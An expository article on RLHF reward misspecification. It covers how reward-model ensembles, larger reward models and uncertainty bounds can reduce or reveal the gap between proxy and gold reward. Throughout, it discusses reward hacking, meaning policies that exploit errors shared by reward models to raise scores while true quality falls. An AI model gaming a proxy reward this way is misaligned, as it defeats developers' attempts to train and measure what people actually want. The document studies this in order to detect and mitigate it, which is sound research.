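# Reward-model ensembles and reward-model size as ways to track reward misspecification in RLHF

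## Reward models, ensembles and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People can't grade every response produced during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The scores are only predictions, and past some point the language model tends to produce responses that score well but that people like less. The scores keep rising when this happens, so developers can't detect the problem from the scores alone.

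Two remedies for reward misspecification involve changing the reward model. Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the score is unreliable. Or they can build a single reward model on a larger pretrained language model and hope that it makes fewer errors. Either remedy might reduce the error in the score or show how large it is, but a method can do one without the other.

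### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) describe a standard version of the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on demonstrations of good responses, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, hired labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs within each ranking. Third, they optimized the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, which required no human labels.

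A reward model is a language model with one alteration. Developers take a pretrained model, the backbone, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and attach a head that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

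$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. If $y^+$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y^-$ the one that the labeller rejected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big],$$

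which is small when the model gives high probability to the choices people actually made.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The data therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale. With a single reward model, this is easy to fix by shifting the scores, as Ouyang and colleagues did to make the labellers' demonstrations average zero. It is a more serious problem when combining scores from several reward models, as discussed below.

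### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. The policy's weights don't change. A larger n optimizes the score more strongly.

The usual gauge of that push is the KL divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, which is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses from the optimized policy. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, researchers generally compute it from n alone:

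$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats and 12,500 samples give about 8.4, so each additional nat requires far more samples than the last.

The formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, gave a simple case where it is far too high. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. Individual long free-form responses are usually improbable enough for the formula to be accurate, but short factual answers may not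 be.

The main alternative changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in many small steps, making high-scoring responses gradually more likely. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

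The KL penalty does not account for errors in the reward model. In theory, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that response's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A single scoring error can therefore make a response common even if the initial policy almost never produced it.

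KL values from PPO and best-of-n are not directly comparable, though a curve plotted against KL is informative within one method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for both the improvement and the later decline.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap

The learned score is the proxy reward. Reward misspecification is any systematic difference between the proxy and the reward it should represent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it more narrowly, requiring the proxy to rank some responses in the wrong order. Stiennon and colleagues found a clear example in their summarization work. When a labeller's edit improved a summary by shortening it, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time,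 while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model favoured longer summaries more than its labellers did.

Overoptimization is the stage of training or selection at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that not every exploit follows this pattern, since a policy may exploit an error from the start or raise proxy reward while quality stays flat.

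Measuring overoptimization with human labels requires many judgments, because labellers must judge outputs again at every level of optimization and for every reward model, and the effects are often small. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours for their training set alone. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with a large reward model, which needs only one forward pass per judgment. They used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" model. The initial policy wrote pairs of responses, and they marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, which gave 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, holding back a tenth for validation. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the resulting outputs with the gold model.

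The proxy–gold gap is proxy reward minus gold reward. Each reward model's units and zero point are arbitrary, so the gap is meaningful only when both rewards are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxies on validation data. After the shift, the gap starts at zero, and any later gap results from optimization. The gap can widen while gold reward is still rising, as long as proxy reward rises faster, so a growing gap is an earlier and milder event than overoptimization.

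The gold model, which these experiments treat as the truth, is itself a neural network, so comparing proxies with it cannot reveal flaws they share. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. The comparison works best when the gold model is clearly the stronger one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports switching from an 8-billion-parameter gold model to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for this reason, once the policies and proxies grew to about 3 billion parameters. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, instead used a 3-billion-parameter gold model to judge a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on the ground that the smaller model had seen more training data.

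### How researchers build an ensemble

An ensemble needs members that differ, and the ways of making them differ vary a great deal in cost.

The most compute-intensive way to build a reward-model ensemble begins with pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data, using a different seed each time. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could assemble five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

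Most groups cannot afford repeated pretraining, so they vary only the fine-tuning seed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of one pretrained model on the same data with the same settings. The seed changed only the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the examples. They gave every member the full dataset because members trained on less data performed worse individually.

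Low-rank adapters (LoRA) use even fewer resources. The backbone's weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and ensemble member $i$ adds its own correction $B_iA_i$, the product of two thin matrices that often have less than 1% as many parameters as the model. Zhai and colleagues found that adapters that differed only in their random initialization gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the members were too similar, so they added a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters' $A$ matrices towards linear independence.

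One low-compute way to build an ensemble is to attach several small heads to one backbone, so that they all use the same internal representation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes a version in which a penalty keeps each head near its own random starting weights so that the heads do not all converge on one solution. It also covers dropout, which makes a pseudo-ensemble from one model by randomly switching off parts of it on each pass.

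These ensembles save resources by sharing components between members. Heads on one backbone share nearly everything, and even members with separate pretraining share the preference data. Disagreement between members cannot reveal errors they all make. The number of members, K, is also distinct from the size of each member. Five reward models of 1.3 billion parameters have 6.5 billion parameters in total, but none has the knowledge of a single model that large.

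### Three rules for combining the scores

Once K members have scored a response, the policy still needs one number to optimize. Coste and colleagues compared three rules. Mean optimization takes the average,

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i(x,y).$$

Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score,

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x,y) = \min_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average,

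$$R_{\text{unc}}(x,y) = R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i(x,y) - R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose all five members give response A a score of 2, while four give response B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 7. B has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2, so one faulty member is enough to change which response the policy is trained to prefer. A has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty lowers B's score to −0.68 and leaves A's at 2. Using the minimum, the worst-case rule, requires no coefficient to tune and avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. It may also reject a good response because one member underrates it.

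The last two rules lower the effective reward where the reward model is uncertain, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism. The mean is not pessimistic, but it can still reduce the proxy–gold gap because members' individual errors partly cancel. An improvement in gold reward under an ensemble therefore does not prove that disagreement tracked the error.

The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of the reward scale open, which matters when members' scores are combined. If one member scores every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do, it will supply the minimum for practically every response, and worst-case optimization becomes optimization against a single model. The same offset also raises the variance across members, so it is treated as disagreement. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared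 sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every member towards a common zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

Some groups, including Zhai and colleagues, measure disagreement by the standard deviation instead of the variance. This choice affects $\lambda$ because if all scores double, the mean and the standard deviation double but the variance quadruples. A $\lambda$ tuned for the variance on one set of reward models may therefore be wrong for another.

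### Lack of knowledge and noisy labels

Disagreement among ensemble members estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and which more data could reduce. Label noise instead arises because people differ about which response is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Collecting more comparisons will not make them agree more, but it will give a more precise estimate of how they split.

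When a single reward model predicts a preference of 50%, people may be evenly divided, or the model's training data may have contained nothing like these responses. An ensemble can in principle distinguish the two cases. If every member predicts 50%, the members have probably learned that opinion is split. If some predict 10% and others 90%, the training data don't determine the preference.

Label noise adds to epistemic uncertainty, because noisy comparisons carry less information and make ensemble members more likely to fit random quirks of the data. Gao and colleagues used synthetic labels without noise, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in one version of their dataset to make it more like human annotation. Results from the noise-free and noisy versions are best interpreted separately.

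### Two remedies, three questions

An ensemble gives each response a combined score and a measure of how much its members disagree. A larger single reward model gives only a score, which is usually more accurate than a smaller model's but doesn't show where the remaining errors lie. Among models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of model size added about 1.8% to accuracy on held-out comparisons, and each doubling of the training data added about 1.1%.

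A single reward model's size does not by itself provide an error signal, but developers can add an uncertainty method that does. *RewardUQ* includes one that treats the weights of the final linear head as uncertain and computes a spread of plausible rewards from them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains the reward model to output several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the interval as the measure of uncertainty.

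Cost does not settle the choice between an ensemble and a larger reward model. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles are cheaper, because a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained backbone, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning an existing one several times. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calls the computing cost of ensembles prohibitive when a large model must score responses throughout training. The first claim is about the cost of pretraining, and the second is about the cost of scoring. A developer who can download a larger open model avoids most of the pretraining cost.

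The comparison between ensembles and larger models thus breaks up into three questions:

1. Does adding members to an ensemble make its disagreement a better guide to the proxy–gold gap?
2. Does building the members on a larger backbone make their disagreement a better guide?
3. Does a larger reward model err so much less that a warning signal becomes less necessary?

An experiment that reports only final gold reward cannot answer the questions about members and backbones, because those questions concern the signal. The question about necessity concerns the size of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies reach higher gold reward, which is evidence in favour of larger reward models. However, the 2026 study *HARVE* tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a sound response and one written to exploit reward-model weaknesses. On average the models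 scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than some models of 3 and 8 billion. The models came from different families with different training data, so the result cannot isolate the effect of size, but it does show that parameter count alone is not enough to judge a reward model's reliability.

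## What theory says disagreement and model size can reveal

A simple model of the errors shows precisely why disagreement can't reveal mistakes that all ensemble members share. It also helps show which errors a larger reward model could remove.

### Shared and independent error

Let $g(x,y)$ be the gold reward of a response, on the same scale as the proxy scores. The score from member $i$ is then

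$$r_i(x,y) = g(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon_i(x,y).$$

Every member has the same shared error $b$ and its own independent error $\varepsilon_i$, which has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. One can think of $b$ as the average error over all the training runs that might have produced a member, and of $\varepsilon_i$ as one run's random deviation from that average. Both $b$ and $\tau$ can vary from response to response. If $b$ were the same for every response, it would do no harm, because it wouldn't change which response scores highest.

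The average of the $K$ scores is $\bar r = g + b + \bar\varepsilon$. Subtracting it from a member's score removes both $g$ and $b$:

$$r_i - \bar r = \varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon.$$

The squares of these differences add up to $(K-1)\tau^2$ on average. The sample variance, which divides their sum by $K-1$, therefore has the same expected value for every ensemble size:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)^2\right] = \tau^2 .$$

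The expected squared error of the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r - g)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K}.$$

Adding members pushes $\tau^2/K$ towards zero but does not change $b^2$. A larger ensemble therefore gives a more accurate average, up to a limit, and a more precise estimate of $\tau^2$, but it never reveals $b$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a geometric argument. It separates the error that moves all scores together from the error specific to each judge. The shared error changes the ensemble mean, so search can exploit it, but disagreement measures only the judge-specific error.

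A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of $\tau^2$ for a single response. If the independent errors are Gaussian, the standard deviation of the sample variance, relative to $\tau^2$, is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 0.71 for five members and 0.32 for twenty. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 201 members. With five members, the sample variance lies between about 0.2 and 2.4 times the true $\tau^2$ in 90% of cases, so one response can show ten times the disagreement of another by chance. This noise matters most when developers penalize individual responses. If they only track average disagreement over thousands of responses during training, much of the noise averages out and a small ensemble may be enough.

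### A worked example

Suppose five members score a response with gold reward 0, shared error $b=2$ and individual errors with standard deviation $\tau=0.5$. The mean score is about 2.0. The lowest of five Gaussian draws is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is $2 - 1.163\times0.5 \approx 1.42$. The variance with divisor $K$ has expected value $0.25\times\frac{4}{5}=0.2$, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted score is about 1.9. All three rules overrate the response by at least 1.4 points on average.

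The table compares it with two other responses. One has the same shared error but more disagreement. The other is truly better and has no shared error.

| Response | Gold reward | $b$ | $\tau$ | Mean | Expected minimum | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated, members agree | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 1.9 |
| Overrated, members disagree | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
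| Accurately scored | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.9 |

When the members agree about the overrated response, it beats the better, accurately scored response by one point under every rule. A larger $\lambda$ would lower both scores equally. Adding members doesn't help the worst-case rule either. With twenty members, the expected minimum for the overrated response falls to about 1.07, but the expected minimum for the better response falls by the same amount.

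When the members disagree about the overrated response, the worst-case rule ranks the better response first, 0.42 to 0.26. The uncertainty-weighted rule doesn't at $\lambda=0.5$ but would at $\lambda=1$. Pessimism can therefore reduce the damage from shared error if $\tau$ tends to be large where $b$ is large. This is plausible because unfamiliar responses might raise both, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

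Streamflow forecasting is an example of this partial success. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks that differed only in random seed on records from 269 river catchments in Western Canada. Sorting the forecasts by the spread among the networks ranked the errors almost perfectly. But the errors were about twice as large as the spread implied at ordinary flows, about four times as large at the highest predicted flows, and 18 times as large for flows above any in the training record. Some of that excess is measurement noise, which no ensemble's spread would show. Sorting by predicted flow alone ranked the errors almost as well, so the ranking is less impressive than it looks.

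Correlated errors can easily produce such ratios. If any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$ across responses, disagreement captures only a fraction $1-\rho$ of each member's error variance. At $\rho=0.8$, the average of a large ensemble is typically off by twice the spread among its members, and at $\rho=0.9$ by three times. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly reward models' errors correlate.

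### What optimization does to the two errors

The analysis so far assumes a fixed response. Policy optimization instead selects responses with high scores, and so favors those with large positive errors. Suppose that 100 candidate responses have equal gold reward, and that the shared error and each member's independent error are both Gaussian across responses with standard deviation 1. Best-of-n sampling with a single reward model then picks a response that the model overrates by about 3.5 points on average. Averaging the scores of five members reduces this to 2.7 points, twenty members to 2.6, and infinitely many to 2.5. Five members therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in the proxy–gold gap, and the 2.5 points that remain with infinitely many members come from shared error.

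*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more general argument for why averaging helps. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two aligned policies by the distance between the reward functions that produced them, measured on the initial policy's responses. If the proxy is close to the gold reward on those responses, improvements in one carry over to the other. The paper then derives how fast the average of reward models from different training runs converges. But in the notation above, that average converges to $g+b$, which equals the gold reward only if the shared error $b$ is zero.

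A penalty on disagreement also shifts the search toward responses for which $g+b-\lambda\tau^2$ is large, including responses that the members all overrate by similar amounts. Falling disagreement during training could therefore mean that the policy has returned to responses like those in the members' training data, or that it has found errors all the members share. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or a gold model, but that evidence can be noisy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that if researchers estimate each judge's error by subtracting a noisy measure of quality, the same noise enters every estimate and looks like shared error.

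### Capacity error and data error

More members can't reduce $b$, but a larger reward model may. Let $\bar r_{\text{size}}$ be the average score over training runs for reward models of a given size, and let $\bar r_\infty$ be the same average for an imaginary model of unlimited capacity, trained on the same preference data. Then

$$b = \underbrace{(\bar r_{\text{size}} - \bar r_\infty)}_{\text{capacity error}} + \underbrace{(\bar r_\infty - g)}_{\text{data error}}.$$

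Capacity error arises when the backbone can't represent a distinction that matters. If a small model can't tell a valid proof from a plausible invalid one, five copies of it trained with different seeds can't either, but a larger model might. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics study, found a bias of this kind in neural networks that ensembling couldn't remove and only more expressive networks reduced significantly.

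Data error remains however large the model becomes. Labellers may favour confident answers over correct ones, or the comparisons may leave out the kind of response the policy later learns to produce. Extra parameters needn't help with either problem, and can even increase the total error. Suppose labellers overrate confident answers by one point and a small reward model learns only half of that preference. Its data error is 1, its capacity error is −0.5 and its shared error is 0.5. A larger model that learns the labellers' preference perfectly has no capacity error and a shared error of 1.

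Experiments with a gold reward model largely leave out this problem because the gold model supplies the labels. These labels may contain random noise or cover too little, but they have no systematic bias relative to the gold reward. Such experiments are therefore relatively favourable to larger reward models, although a limited supply of comparisons restricts how much a larger model can improve.

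An ensemble might be expected at least to reveal missing data, since epistemic uncertainty is by definition the kind that more data could reduce. But members trained on one dataset reveal only part of it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split the variance of a prediction into a part due to the training seed $\gamma$ and a part due to the dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(r\mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[r\mid D]\big).$$

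If the members of an ensemble differ only in their random seed, the variance across them estimates $\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(r\mid D)$ for the one dataset they share. Any peculiarity of that dataset affects all the members, so it counts as part of $b$, even though a fresh sample of comparisons might well correct it.

Jiménez and colleagues illustrated this with a synthetic curve from which they could draw unlimited data. The members of a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset disagreed less than models trained on 20 datasets with ten seeds each. Bootstrapping, which resamples the dataset for each member, still underestimated the variation. In a region where the curve was hard to learn and regularization kept the networks from fitting it, the members made similar errors and disagreed little. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking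 for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

They also question how much capacity matters in modern networks, which can in principle approximate almost any function. They attribute the more important bias to finite data and the regularization that training requires. A larger model doesn't automatically remove this bias.

### Disagreement among larger members

Even if a larger backbone reduces $b$, theory gives a reason to doubt that disagreement among larger members is a better warning. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random-feature regressors, simplified neural networks that compute fixed random features of the input and train only the final layer. They considered models with more features than training examples, which can fit the training data exactly. They proved that, under mild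 conditions and without regularization, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

If $h$ is the prediction of one finite model and $h_\infty$ that of the infinitely wide one, the variance among members is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-h_\infty)^2\big].$$

In this setting, disagreement measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member were infinitely wide, not how far the infinitely wide model is from the truth. The average of the small models already matches the infinitely wide model, so limited width causes only independent error. This equivalence fails when the models have fewer features than training examples, and capacity error in the sense used above then returns.

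With Gaussian features, the variance equals a term that depends on the test input and the training data, divided by $D-N-1$, where $D$ is now the number of features and $N$ the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, going from 2,001 to 11,001 features cuts the variance to a tenth. The ensemble members then agree much more closely, but any error of the infinitely wide model is unchanged. Larger models could therefore disagree less without being correspondingly more accurate, which would make their disagreement a weaker warning of error.

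The Gaussian case also best justifies using disagreement to measure uncertainty. In that case, the variance among ensemble members is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. Dern and colleagues showed that this relationship doesn't hold in general for other features. In their simulations with ReLU features, which are common in neural networks, the two variances differed substantially.

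Random-feature models of every width draw their features from the same distribution, so extra width only adds more features of the same kind. A reward model with a larger pretrained backbone computes different features, so the theorem doesn't imply that several small reward models match one large one. The theorem is most relevant to ensembles whose members share a backbone and differ only in small heads.

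### A bound from the last layer

Researchers can also estimate how far a score might be wrong without using an ensemble. A reward model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers $e(x,y)$ produced by its last hidden layer, and multiplies it by a vector of learned weights $\hat\phi$ to get the score. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used a new response's embedding to estimate how well the preference data determine those weights in the direction of that embedding.

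Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}\,e(x,y)} + \text{const},$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $r^*$ is the true reward, which plays the role of the gold reward. The multiplier $c$ depends on the preference data and grows as $\delta$ shrinks. (The paper calls it $b$, but it has nothing to do with the shared error.) The matrix $M_D$ summarizes the embeddings of all chosen and rejected responses in the training data:

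$$M_D = \alpha I + \sum_{i}\;\sum_{y\in\{y_i^+,\,y_i^-\}} e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top,$$

with a small constant $\alpha$ that ensures the matrix has an inverse.

A two-dimensional example shows how the square root behaves. Suppose 1,000 training embeddings are $(1,0)$, ten are $(0,1)$, and $\alpha=1$. Then $M_D$ has 1,001 and 11 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with embedding $(1,0)$ gets $\sqrt{1/1001}\approx0.03$, and one with embedding $(0,1)$ gets $\sqrt{1/11}\approx0.30$. The bound is nearly ten times wider where data are scarce. Developers can compute the inverse of $M_D$ in advance, so scoring a new response takes little extra computation.

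The proof has two main steps. Zhang and colleagues first use results on logistic models to show that the learned weights $\hat\phi$ are probably close to the ideal weights $\phi^*$, with distance measured by $M_D$. They then write the true reward as

$$r^*(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top\phi^* + \phi_0^\top\,\nabla_w e(x,y;w_0)\,(w^*-w_0),$$

where $\phi_0$ and $w_0$ are the initial weights of the final layer and of the rest of the network, and $w^*$ are the ideal weights for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the distance between $\hat\phi$ and $\phi^*$ into the square-root expression. What remains is the correction for the difference between $w^*$ and $w_0$, and the additive constant is an upper limit on its size.

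This step of the proof requires an infinitely wide network. In that limit, and with suitable initialization, training moves each weight so little that the network is almost linear in its weights. The proof also assumes that a matrix called the neural tangent kernel is positive definite, which ensures that the network can distinguish the training examples. Real reward models have finite width, and fine-tuning may change their embeddings considerably. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumptions by citing earlier work that successfully used similar ones for language models.

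They also drop the constant when comparing responses, because adding the same number to every bound doesn't change their order. But the constant is only an upper limit on the correction. The actual correction can vary between responses from near zero to near that limit, and the square-root expression doesn't show how large it is for a given response. If the embedding misses something that determines quality, the error can be large even for a response that closely resembles the training data.

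The bound also requires that the network can represent the true reward and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with that reward. The proof needs $\hat\phi$ to be close to ideal weights, so it fails if no ideal $\phi^*$ and $w^*$ exist. Random labelling errors are enough to break the Bradley–Terry assumption. If 30% of labels are flipped, the better response wins at most 70% of the time, whereas under Bradley–Terry its chance of winning approaches 100% as the gap in quality grows. Systematic bias is worse. When labellers consistently favour length, the reward that best explains their choices includes a bonus for length. The theorem could then hold exactly for that reward, and more biased data would tighten the bound around it, while the reward developers wanted lies far outside the bound.

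A further difficulty comes from the use of comparisons, which contain no information about directions in which the paired embeddings never differ. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* takes this into account by building its matrix from differences:

$$H = \alpha I + \sum_i w_i\,(e_i^+ - e_i^-)(e_i^+ - e_i^-)^\top .$$

The weights $w_i$ are larger for pairs whose two responses get similar rewards from the model, although *RewardUQ* omits the weights to save computation. Suppose that every training pair contains two responses of equal length, and that one coordinate of the embedding records length. We can't tell from these data whether people prefer longer responses. The uncertainty about length stays high with $H$, but $M_D$ makes it low because length appears in so many embeddings. If the policy then starts writing longer responses, the bound from $M_D$ may be far too narrow.

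When training policies, Zhang and colleagues tuned $c^2$, trying values of 1, 5, 10 and 15, instead of computing $c$ from the theorem. The result is a relative measure of unfamiliarity. Whether it follows the proxy–gold gap is an empirical question, which they tested with a gold model.

### Distributional reward models

The usual rules for including uncertainty in the policy's objective subtract a multiple of the variance or take the minimum score, with little explanation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* starts from a distributional reward model, which gives a probability distribution $p(r\mid x,y)$ over the possible rewards of a response, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The distribution can come from the scores of an ensemble or from a Bayesian final layer. The paper then derives two formulas for the effective reward $\tilde r$, the single number that should replace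 the ordinary score in KL-penalized training. Their corrections for uncertainty have opposite signs.

The Bayesian route introduces an imaginary event $O$, that a response is "optimal", and gives it probability $e^{r/\beta}$ when the reward is $r$. Here $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and a shift of the scale keeps all rewards at or below zero so that the probability never exceeds 1. Since the reward is uncertain, the probability that a response is optimal is the average $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior, then gives

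$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Matching this to $\pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the form of the best policy for a known reward, gives the effective reward

$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

To expand it, write $r=\mu+d$, where $d$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. To second order, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{d/\beta}]\approx 1+\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, and so

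$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}} \approx \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Variance enters as a bonus because the method averages exponentials of the reward, which gives high rewards far more weight than low ones. Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't require this bonus. If developers instead average the usual training objective over the uncertain reward, the effective reward is $\mu$, because the objective is linear in $r$.

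The robust route instead imagines an adversary who may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{robust}} = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives $Q^*(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting $Q^*$ back makes the terms in $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$ cancel and leaves

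$$\tilde r_{\text{robust}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Here the variance term is a penalty. If $p$ is Gaussian, both second-order formulas are exact. The sign of the variance term depends on what developers want from the policy, and no amount of preference data can determine it. The paper recommends the robust version against reward hacking, because high scores are the ones to distrust in that case.

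The robust formula includes all three familiar rules for combining an ensemble. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ becomes very large and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero, and its second-order approximation is uncertainty-weighted optimization with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Under this reading $\beta$ determines $\lambda$, although the paper acknowledges that it uses the same $\beta$ to limit both how far the policy moves from its starting point and how far the adversary moves from $p$. Developers could use a separate value for each.

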